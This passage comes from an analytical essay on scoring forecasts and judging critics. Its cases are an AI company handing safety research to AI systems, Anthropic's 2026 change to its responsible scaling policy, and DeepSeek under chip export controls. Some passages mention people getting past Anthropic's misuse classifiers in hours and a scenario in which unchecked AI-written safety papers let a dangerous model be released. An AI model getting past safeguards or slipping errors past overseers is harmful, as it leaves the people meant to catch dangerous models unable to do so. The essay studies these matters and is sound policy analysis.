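If the same critic exaggerates and forecasts 90%, it rises to 0.33.

We can try this on the company's 15 projects. If the company knows more, it gives each of the five handovers an 80% chance of success and the adviser gives each 60%. Four succeed, so the company's average squared error is 0.16 and the adviser's is 0.20. If the adviser knows more, both say 80% and their errors are equal, so the two situations no longer produce the same record.

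However, a shrewd adviser who knew less might infer that the company would hand over a project only if it knew something, and also say 80%. The scores would then tie in both situations and the problem would return. A company that wanted to win could prevent this by handing over some doubtful projects too, so that the adviser could infer nothing from its choices, but a company that simply did what looked best would not do this. When the adviser knew more, all the extra knowledge concerned projects that the company kept, so a forecast about handovers could not reveal it.

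The method therefore measures how well each side understands the course the company took, which is what we want to know about a critic who claims that a particular plan will fail for a particular reason. People in a dispute may try to avoid discussing that course. Babichenko remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened under choices nobody made.

### A critique that others can check

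The full handover has only one final result, but it will produce many smaller results along the way, and both sides can forecast those.

To be scored, critics need to put numbers on their forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% chance to a 90% chance. A well-argued critique is no substitute for a numerical forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated forecasters' written explanations of their forecasts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the forecasts' accuracy and 0.62 with a measure of the explanations' length, although length had essentially nothing to do with accuracy. Ratings were better at identifying good forecasters over many forecasts, with a correlation of 0.40, but most readers of a strategy critique have only one document.

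The critic should first describe the mechanism by which the flaw would lead to failure. Without it, a correct forecast of failure could come from a mistaken diagnosis. The critic should then list early signs that this mechanism is at work, each with a date and a probability. The dates matter because forecasters whose predictions have not come true tend to claim that the event is still coming. The critic should next give rival explanations for the same signs and a way to tell them apart. Finally, the critic should name a result that would count against the critique. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps agree in advance on which findings would change their confidence.

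Suppose the company will begin its full handover on 1 January 2027. The critique could read:

> The AI systems will write papers faster than staff can check them, so checkers will spend less time on each paper and miss at least one serious error in ten. One of those errors will make a dangerous model look safe, and the company will release it. These forecasts apply to the full handover as written, with the present number of checkers. The chance that a serious error reaches a released model by the end of 2028 is 60%, or 10% if the company hands over only what its staff can check thoroughly. Checking times might also fall because checkers have better tools, in which case they will keep catching errors that an auditor plants. This critique is wrong about the mechanism if a serious error reaches a released model after a checker objected in writing, because the managers were then at fault, or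 if an engineer introduced the danger after the safety tests. An auditor should plant 40 serious errors in June 2027 and another 40 in December. If checkers miss two or fewer both times, the claim about checking is wrong, even if the company later releases a dangerous model.

The threshold in the last paragraph allows for luck. Checkers who miss one error in ten on average will miss two or fewer out of 40 about 22% of the time, but they will do so twice in a row only about 5% of the time.

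The company's defender should forecast the same events:

| Event | Date | Critic | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical time spent checking a paper is less than half of what it was in January | 31 March 2027 | 80% | 40% |
| Checkers miss at least 4 of the first 40 planted errors | 30 June 2027 | 70% | 20% |
| An auditor rechecks 100 approved papers and finds a serious error | 31 December 2027 | 70% | 35% |
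| A serious error reaches a released model | 31 December 2028 | 60% | 20% |

Suppose checking times fall and the checkers miss six planted errors, but the auditor finds nothing wrong in the 100 papers. The critic's average squared error is then 0.21 and the defender's is 0.37. We would have some evidence for the critic a year before the final result was due.

The defender's column also discourages the critic from choosing signs that both sides expect, such as a long queue of papers.

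Three forecasts are still very few, and they are related, since checkers who rush are more likely to miss planted errors. None of the four events tests the critic's claim that the smaller handover has only a 10% chance of failing.

### Why conditional forecasts can favour the wrong plan

The critic's 60% and 10% are conditional forecasts, which Boeken and colleagues recommend for warnings that may change the plan. Even if both forecasts are perfectly accurate, the smaller handover might not cut the risk by the 50 percentage points between them, because confounders can distort this comparison, as they distort failure rates.

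Suppose the company's next model is equally likely to be easy or hard to align. The smaller handover lowers the risk by 10 points in either case:

| | Risk with full handover | Risk with smaller handover |
|---|---|---|
| Model is easy to align | 20% | 10% |
| Model is hard to align | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 30% |

Managers will find out which kind of model they have before they choose. If it is hard to align they will become cautious, and 90% of the time they will choose the smaller handover. If it is easy they will do so only 10% of the time. An outside forecaster knows all this but doesn't know which kind of model it is. Asked how likely failure is if the company chooses the smaller handover, the forecaster should answer

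0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%.

For the full handover, the answer is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%.

The better plan appears almost twice as dangerous as the worse one, because a company that chooses it is probably in trouble already. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is convinced that a mask mandate saves lives may still expect more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments are most likely to do so when many people are dying.

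AI forecasting systems can make this mistake too. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) audits models that predict one series of numbers from others. It uses simulated data, so the researchers know the true effect of a change. In that data, a common cause affects both the thing someone might change and the outcome. As the title indicates, the models forecast associations and not the effects of interventions.

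### Can betting markets fix the comparison?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making decisions with conditional forecasts, a system he calls futarchy. People bet on how well each plan would work if chosen, the organisation adopts the plan with the best price, and everyone who bet on the other plans gets their money back. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices have the same bias even if the market makes the decision. The earliest general statement of the problem that Dynomight knows of is *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, from 2015.

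Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and bets on it pay $1 for heads. Coin A is the slightly better choice. But if other traders may discover the truth about coin B before the market closes, a bet on B is very attractive. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped and the bet will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the bettors will get their money back.

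Someone then ran this market on the betting site Manifold, with an announcement about coin B due 24 hours before it closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders pushed the price of coin B to about 90%.

Dynomight also proves that when bets on a rejected option are void, no change to the payouts can make people always bid what they believe. Two traders might agree about how an option will do if the market chooses it, but disagree about how it would do in the cases where the market rejects it. They should bid the same amount, since no payout depends on the cases they disagree about.

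In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin markets give biased prices but thinks organisations can avoid the problem. The bias arises when decision-makers act on information that appeared after people set the prices. He suggests letting insiders bet and announcing the exact time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that prices at that time already reflect what the decision-makers know. In our example, forecasters who knew that the model was hard to align would give 60% for the full handover and 50% for the smaller one, which is the correct comparison. The AI company would have to tell its forecasters everything its managers know, and outside critics rarely have that information.

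A lottery would also remove the bias, because the choice of plan would not depend on the company's situation. It would remove an incentive to lie as well. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary scoring rules do not make people truthful when only one decision will be made. Suppose a forecaster believes that one plan has a 40% chance of failing and another has a 95% chance. If the company picks the plan with the lower forecast chance of failure and scores the forecast for it, an honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the forecaster lies and says the better plan will almost certainly fail, the company picks the worse one, which is much easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.05.

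*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the remedy, choosing partly at random so that any option could be picked. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies it to bets on whether published studies would hold up if researchers repeated them. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and bets on the repeated studies would pay 20 times as much to make up for that low chance. Bettors then have reason to be careful about every study.

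Nobody is harmed if the lottery picks an uninteresting study, but an AI company using a lottery would have to accept a 5% chance of following a plan it considers more dangerous. It might accept that risk when deciding how many checkers to assign to one small project, but no sensible government would accept it when deciding on a treaty.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger and colleagues avoid the selection problem by asking what would happen if somebody imposed a policy immediately and left everything else as it was. Forecasters then don't have to consider why anyone would adopt it. But usually nobody imposes the policy that way, so there is no result to score. Researchers can run the untried option in simulated games like those of Lee and colleagues, but they can't do that with real policies.

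One solution, reciprocal scoring, divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and report what it finds, your best strategy is to do the same.

The incentive works only if people expect others to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all lazily answer zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, none of them could gain by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to win. This assumes that people who work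 hard will reach the same answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that a similar assumption is necessary for honesty in a related kind of market that settles without an observed outcome. There, forecasters must share the same starting beliefs.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some could win prizes for accuracy, others for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery.

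| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Rewarded for matching the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People rewarded for matching the superforecasters did about as well as those rewarded for matching reality, though slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast. The result is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted a panel of experts who were trying to predict reality, whereas in full reciprocal scoring each group tries to predict the other.

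The second experiment used the full method, with two teams of about a dozen outstanding forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The two teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Their combined forecasts implied that a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. Later research partly supported the rankings. Like the forecasters, it found little benefit from contact tracing, for instance, but it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had thought the best single policy.

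Most participants seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes shaded their answers, by about 15% on average.

### When both groups are wrong

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that the groups can make the same mistake, even without talking to each other, if they read the same epidemiological models and news reports. For example, the teams in the same experiment also forecast how many Americans would die of Covid-19 without any new policy. Their median forecast for 2021 was 110,212, but almost 317,000 had died by late September of that year.

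Their rankings of the policies could still be right, since someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures work best. But the error about 2021 shows that agreement between the groups is weak evidence that their numbers are right. That error could eventually be checked against the death toll, but there is no such check for a policy that nobody tried.

A later forecasting tournament on existential risks also asked people to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better and had good reason to be less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, so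 those with unusual views may have been worse at guessing typical ones. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose extending the method to judge how insightful people's explanations are and the likely impact of ways to reduce risk. For the AI company, one panel could be AI researchers and the other people who have studied failures in aviation or medicine. Both would estimate the chance of a serious error under the smaller handover. Their different training would make them less likely to share a mistake, though both might still overlook how rivals would react.

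Reciprocal scoring works worst for a critic who has noticed something everyone else missed. Karger and colleagues reply that in large teams, somebody else will probably find it. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact independently, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That argument holds for an obscure article but not for a fact in the company's private files. Suppose the critic has learned from a former employee that dozens of safety papers rest on one false assumption. The other panel doesn't know this, so reciprocal scoring would reward the critic for repeating the panel's mistaken estimate. The critic could instead make a dated forecast about the full handover, predicting that an auditor would find the error by December, and would get credit if the auditor did.

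## Did Anthropic's 2026 policy change prove its critics right?

Critics of real AI companies have rarely made forecasts that precise, so people argue afterwards about who predicted what. One such argument is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy (RSP) that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

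Several critics said that events had proved them right, but between them they had made three different predictions:

- The promise to pause would not bind Anthropic.
- Policies like Anthropic's would take the place of stronger regulation.
- Campaigning for a pause, or for laws to slow AI down, would do more good than persuading companies to adopt such policies.

A critic could be right about the promise and wrong about everything else.

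### How the 2023 policy was supposed to work

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because those levels were for models several generations away.

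Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. It repeated in October 2024, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But version 2 of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, according to a clause quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic would then have to admit the risk and press the US government to act.

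Anthropic hoped its staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy and governments would turn it into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade others that the danger was real. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too difficult for one company.

### What critics and defenders wrote in 2023

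In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy had no teeth. A more sympathetic participant called it an "IOU" on the most important questions, because it still left ASL-4 blank, but thought this was probably acceptable.

The sympathetic participant gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model needed ASL-3 safeguards first. The critic roughly agreed, so the result could not have favoured either of them. The forecast lapsed because Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, before the two years were up. In February 2026 the company said the higher levels were still largely undefined.

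The two disagreed more usefully about safety tests. The critic doubted that anyone could write tests that would hold up when billions of dollars depended on a company passing them. The sympathetic participant expected reasonably good tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 to be possible.

On regulation, the critic feared that the policy would win over people worried about AI, and that anyone who objected later would have little influence left. James Payor, quoted in the same dialogue, thought the name "responsible scaling policy" made it harder to coordinate a halt to AI. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, expected the framework to do harm by default and proposed building on standard risk management instead. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, agreed that voluntary action by companies was not enough, but expected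 their policies to make effective regulation easier.

Defenders also differed about the pause. When someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would stop, Evan Hubinger, who works there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would force the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. In a comment under the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) maintains that the aim was always to build a consensus that would lead to regulation, never a voluntary pause by one company. If Anthropic never pauses, that counts much more against Hubinger's forecast than against Karnofsky's view.

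### What Anthropic changed

Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model until it has adequate safeguards. It now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry would need. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals, and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its models, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report.

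Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives a further argument for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, but does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether he is right. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that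 such decisions had become more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's (2026) version log lists three more revisions by the end of May, none of which restored the promise. On 2 April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. On 29 April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to limit the influence of profit on the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. On 26 May it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

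### Did the promise bind?

The promise did not bind Anthropic in the way some of its employees had said it would, because the company could cancel it when it expected keeping it to be burdensome. Strictly, the promise was never tested, because Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking its policy. But it withdrew the promise partly because it expected to face that choice. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The only plausible ways to meet the requirements by then were to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict Anthropic's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky thought either would be a mistake.

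Hubinger answered that the 2023 remark was only about whether the written conditions were clear, not about whether Anthropic might later change them. Oliver Habryka, a critic who helps run the forum LessWrong, compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy, shares the messages, and tells an angry user that the old policy was perfectly clear. Habryka's argument is stronger, because people who ask when a company would pause want to know what it will do. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and said this deserved criticism.

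Critics gave several reasons why the promise would fail, and Anthropic's statements support more than one of them:

| Why the promise failed | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody could meet the later requirements in time | A RAND report that Anthropic cites calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" |
| Rivals would not stop | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead |
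| Tests could not show when a model became dangerous | Models passed most quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results |
| Governments did not join in | Anthropic reports little progress on safety at the federal level |

If more than one of these would have been enough to cause the change, we can't give all the credit to whoever named one of them. But the third row does help settle the disagreement in the 2023 dialogue. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", which is closer to what the critic expected. The match is imperfect, because the critic worried mainly that companies would find ways to pass the tests. When a reader asked in the comments under Mowshowitz's article whether anybody had predicted the problem that actually arose, in which a company can neither rule out a danger nor demonstrate it, nobody gave a clear example.

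Habryka's prediction was more specific. In the debate under Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic staff that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and that the company would change its requirement to do so before it had to meet it. If Habryka remembers correctly, the prediction was right about both the outcome and an important part of the cause. Habryka gave this account after the event, but named someone who could confirm it.

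Other people's claims to have predicted the change vary in quality. By September 2025, a commenter in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* had written that if an RSP ever got in the way of a release, the company would swiftly revise either the policy or its tests. This came before version 3.0, but it covered two possible outcomes and was wrong about the speed, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. A smaller revision fits the prediction better, though the commenter may already have known about it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

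Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, claimed he had been right to call the policy empty. One of Mowshowitz's readers looked for an earlier written statement of that view and found none. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a 2024 event, in front of about 30 people. Those people have good reason to give Yudkowsky credit, but everyone else has to rely on their memories.

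Yudkowsky also asked people to judge this cynicism only by outcomes, not by promises that companies have yet to keep. That is reasonable, but without a deadline, a cynic can count every broken promise as a success and say that the company has not broken the others yet. Mowshowitz, who also believes that Anthropic broke its commitments, has however promised to admit being wrong if the company ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

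None of this shows that Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka thinks the company should stop building more powerful models, but he also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. And one company's change of policy doesn't show that no company will ever hold back a model for safety reasons.

### What Anthropic says the policy achieved

Anthropic claims three successes for the old policy: stronger safeguards, similar policies at other companies, and influence on legislation. Each is a claim about what would have happened without the policy, so it needs the same scrutiny as the critics' claims.

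The best evidence concerns safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. The policy also made it easier to get help from the many departments that were needed but had other work to do. When staff later considered weakening a safeguard, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

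These are the kind of evidence used in process tracing, and Karnofsky saw many of them directly. Still, he helped invent RSPs, and Anthropic might have built classifiers anyway. Some rivals have built them too, although Anthropic suggests they followed its example. Plans from before September 2023 would be stronger evidence, because they could show whether Anthropic already intended to do this work.

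It is less clear whether the classifiers were worth the effort. Habryka argued that anyone could get around a model's safeguards in about ten hours. Thomas replied that the test Habryka cited involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers were not then meant to cover. One of the people behind the test agreed, but said they had later got past the biological safeguards too, in about 40 hours, using a flaw that had since been fixed. So Habryka's example was a poor one, but the safeguards did have a serious weakness. Karnofsky also concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time.

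The evidence about rivals is weaker. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. But Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were promoting such policies in 2023, and participants in the 2023 dialogue already knew that OpenAI was preparing its own version under a different name. So a common cause could explain much of the similarity. Anthropic may have made the other companies move faster or promise more, but the order of events doesn't show that they would have done nothing without it.

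On legislation, Anthropic claims only that the principles behind these policies "helped to inform" early rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require the developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks clearly resemble an RSP, which is good evidence that lawmakers drew on what companies were already doing, but not that lawmakers would have passed nothing without that example.

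### Did such policies displace stronger laws?

The same laws are evidence for Christiano's expectation that RSPs would make regulation easier, but they do little to refute the critics, because a policy could make weak laws easier to pass and strong ones harder. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, voluntary policies help lawmakers pass rules that match existing practice, but may also discourage them from going further. In Karnofsky's view, none of the laws Anthropic lists came close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

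Anthropic can't easily take credit for the laws while dismissing this objection. If its example was influential enough to shape SB 53, it could also have influenced what lawmakers left out. Critics who call the policy an empty gesture likewise have to explain how it could have held back regulation. A promise that doesn't restrain the company may still reassure legislators, but the critics need evidence that this one did.

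So far there is little evidence that it did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, suggested that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider tougher rules. Thomas asked how this had made regulation worse, and replied that the company had meant to improve regulation by showing that such commitments worked, so that governments could make them law. Thomas said this failed partly because politics changed, partly because other companies did not adopt enough of the substance, and partly because precise thresholds turned out to be very hard to set years in advance. Thomas saw this last failure as a kind of success, because a voluntary trial had exposed a bad rule before anyone made it law.

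The timing of events doesn't show whether RSPs displaced regulation either. Karnofsky notes that companies introduced RSPs when the prospects for strict AI regulation were near their peak. Scientists had just begun to warn publicly of catastrophe, and Britain was about to hold an international summit on AI safety. Enthusiasm would probably have faded somewhat whatever Anthropic did, so we would expect a decline after 2023 whether or not RSPs contributed to it. We also can't make a comparison with a country that RSPs did not reach, because companies published them for everyone to read.

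Records of meetings with lawmakers may provide better evidence. If officials dropped a strict proposal and gave the companies' own policies as the reason, that would support the critics. If early drafts contained nothing about catastrophic risk until someone showed the drafters an RSP, that would support Christiano. Without such records, the withdrawal of Anthropic's promise is weak evidence, because it shows that voluntary policies are a poor substitute for laws but not that lawmakers treated them as one.

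### Would campaigning for a pause have done more?

In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Habryka says that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between trying to persuade governments that AI was already advancing too fast and asking companies and governments to commit to slowing down if tests revealed a danger. Habryka, who had favoured persuading governments, estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding went into conditional commitments instead, and calls this a huge waste.

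Another participant replied that Habryka's perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine". The participant immediately limited this concession to Habryka's earlier views, and said they still rejected significant claims in the new comment.

A defender of RSPs drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Political support for slowing AI down had been much weaker than they had hoped. They thought this was bad for RSPs but an even bigger reason to doubt movements calling for an immediate pause, which needed even more support. They also argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. It would have prevented almost no risk, because the models of that time were not dangerous enough, and researchers would have lost years of useful work on real models.

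Habryka answered that the comparison was unfair because the alternative was never a sudden pause in 2023. It was to explain the danger to lawmakers directly and seek measures that would slow companies down immediately, such as legal liability for harm, taxes on AI chips or a halt to building data centres. Habryka also said that political support in 2026 was about as strong as Habryka had expected in 2023, or slightly stronger. If that memory is accurate, the weak support was expected and should not count against Habryka's view.

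A more serious problem with the defender's argument is that it treats political support as fixed, when the purpose of a campaign is to change it. I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes this complaint about Anthropic and argues that the company could have built support by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money, but nobody has tried either course.

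Weak support in 2026 is only slight evidence that no campaign could have raised it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that support had a 90% chance of being weak if no campaign could have raised it, and an 85% chance if a large campaign could have raised it but only a small one took place. Weak support then favours the pessimists by only 90 to 85, or about 1.06 to 1. To learn much more, we would have to see the results of a large campaign.

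It is also unclear how large the actual campaigns were. A member of METR's staff replied that the organisation had taken only two or three people from full-time technical work on AI safety. Someone else listed 14 colleagues with a long history in the field, and the two argued about which colleagues counted. The defender of RSPs thought that testing models for dangerous capabilities had attracted more resources than if-then commitments at almost every point, and had other uses. If most of the money spent on testing would have been spent on it anyway, abandoning RSPs would have freed much less for campaigning than Habryka supposes.

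Anthropic mentions the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as a success for policies like its own. Habryka cites the Act as an example of direct regulation, because it imposes duties on all developers of advanced models whether or not a test has revealed a danger. As long as each side can claim the same law as support for its strategy, new legislation will not settle which strategy was better.

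## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls had failed?

Both sides of the argument over American chip exports to China also claim the same event as proof. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips as powerful as the A100, which Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, had released in 2020. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the aim was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips.

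Critics say the controls have the side effects of teaching Chinese developers, who have fewer good chips, to get more out of each one, and of pushing China to build up its own chip industry because it can't rely on foreign suppliers. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, argues that the controls have already sped up China's efforts to close the gap in chips. If these side effects were large enough, Chinese AI would end up further ahead with the controls than without them.

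### How each side read R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company less than two years old, released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek had the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS considers DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

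Much of the shock came from how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. It reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. But the figure covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The AI Futures Project puts the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. That is probably too high, because it is about what the consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek and its parent company spent on all their servers, which are also used for other work.

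Nine days after the release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. If DeepSeek's reported costs were accurate, its engineers had found efficient methods because they could not simply buy more chips. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blamed gaps in the rules, saying the US government had let Nvidia sell China chips nearly as good as the banned ones, done too little about smuggling and given companies time to stockpile. CSIS agreed that the first rules were flawed, but asked how much further ahead China might be without them.

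All of them were explaining something that had already happened. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025), published ten days before R1 came out, had pointed out that Chinese developers could make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. That deserves more credit than an explanation written afterwards. But Hampton also cited research that found the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved every eight or nine months from 2012 to 2023. Most of those gains came before the controls, so the controls can't have caused them.

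### Three possible histories

| US policy from October 2022 | How Chinese AI does |
|---|---|
| No controls | Unknown |
| The controls as the government applied them | DeepSeek releases R1 in January 2025 |
| Tighter controls from the start, with no H800 sales | Unknown |

People who call R1 proof that the controls failed often compare what happened with what they think Washington had hoped for. That can show that the policy fell short, but not whether it made a difference. Brookings compares what happened with what would have happened without controls when it claims that they may be accelerating China. RAND compares it with what would have happened if the rules had worked from the beginning, and argues that DeepSeek would then have found V3 harder to train.

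Brookings and RAND could both be right. Mild scarcity might make engineers more inventive, while severe scarcity might stop them from testing their ideas.

CSIS uses the same comparison as Brookings but reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because Brookings emphasises how efficiently Chinese developers use their chips, while CSIS focuses on how capable Chinese AI has become. Suppose the controls halved a company's supply of chips and led it to use them 1.5 times as efficiently. It would then have 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the useful computing power it would otherwise have had, so the controls would have set it back despite making it more efficient.

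### The chips that DeepSeek could buy

The controls China faced were also much looser than their designers intended. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of these limits. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. It also lightly re-engineered its newer H100 to make the H800.

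Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of chips to China over roughly that period, although some were not for AI. Buyers in China had little reason to smuggle chips while the legal ones were good enough.

It is unclear how much worse the H800 was than the H100. RAND says the H800 matched it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, which CSIS attributes to their use of H800s. Both could be true if RAND means a single chip and Liang means a large cluster, where slow links between chips leave them idle.

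DeepSeek also had a stockpile of chips from before the ban. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other companies in China had as many. This weakens the theory that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive.

Smuggling may have helped too. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but by early 2024 it was well under way. Journalists interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. SemiAnalysis claims that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have at least 10,000 banned H100s. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, and its methods support this, since many of them suit chips with slow links, like the H800. But it could still have used H100s for its experiments or for R1.

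### Other explanations for DeepSeek's success

High-Flyer made its money partly from high-speed trading, in which a few billionths of a second can decide who profits. It was working obsessively on efficient computing before DeepSeek existed and the United States restricted chip exports. Its engineers might have built something like V3 under any export policy.

They may also have benefited from American models. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. As evidence, CSIS notes that early versions often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were.

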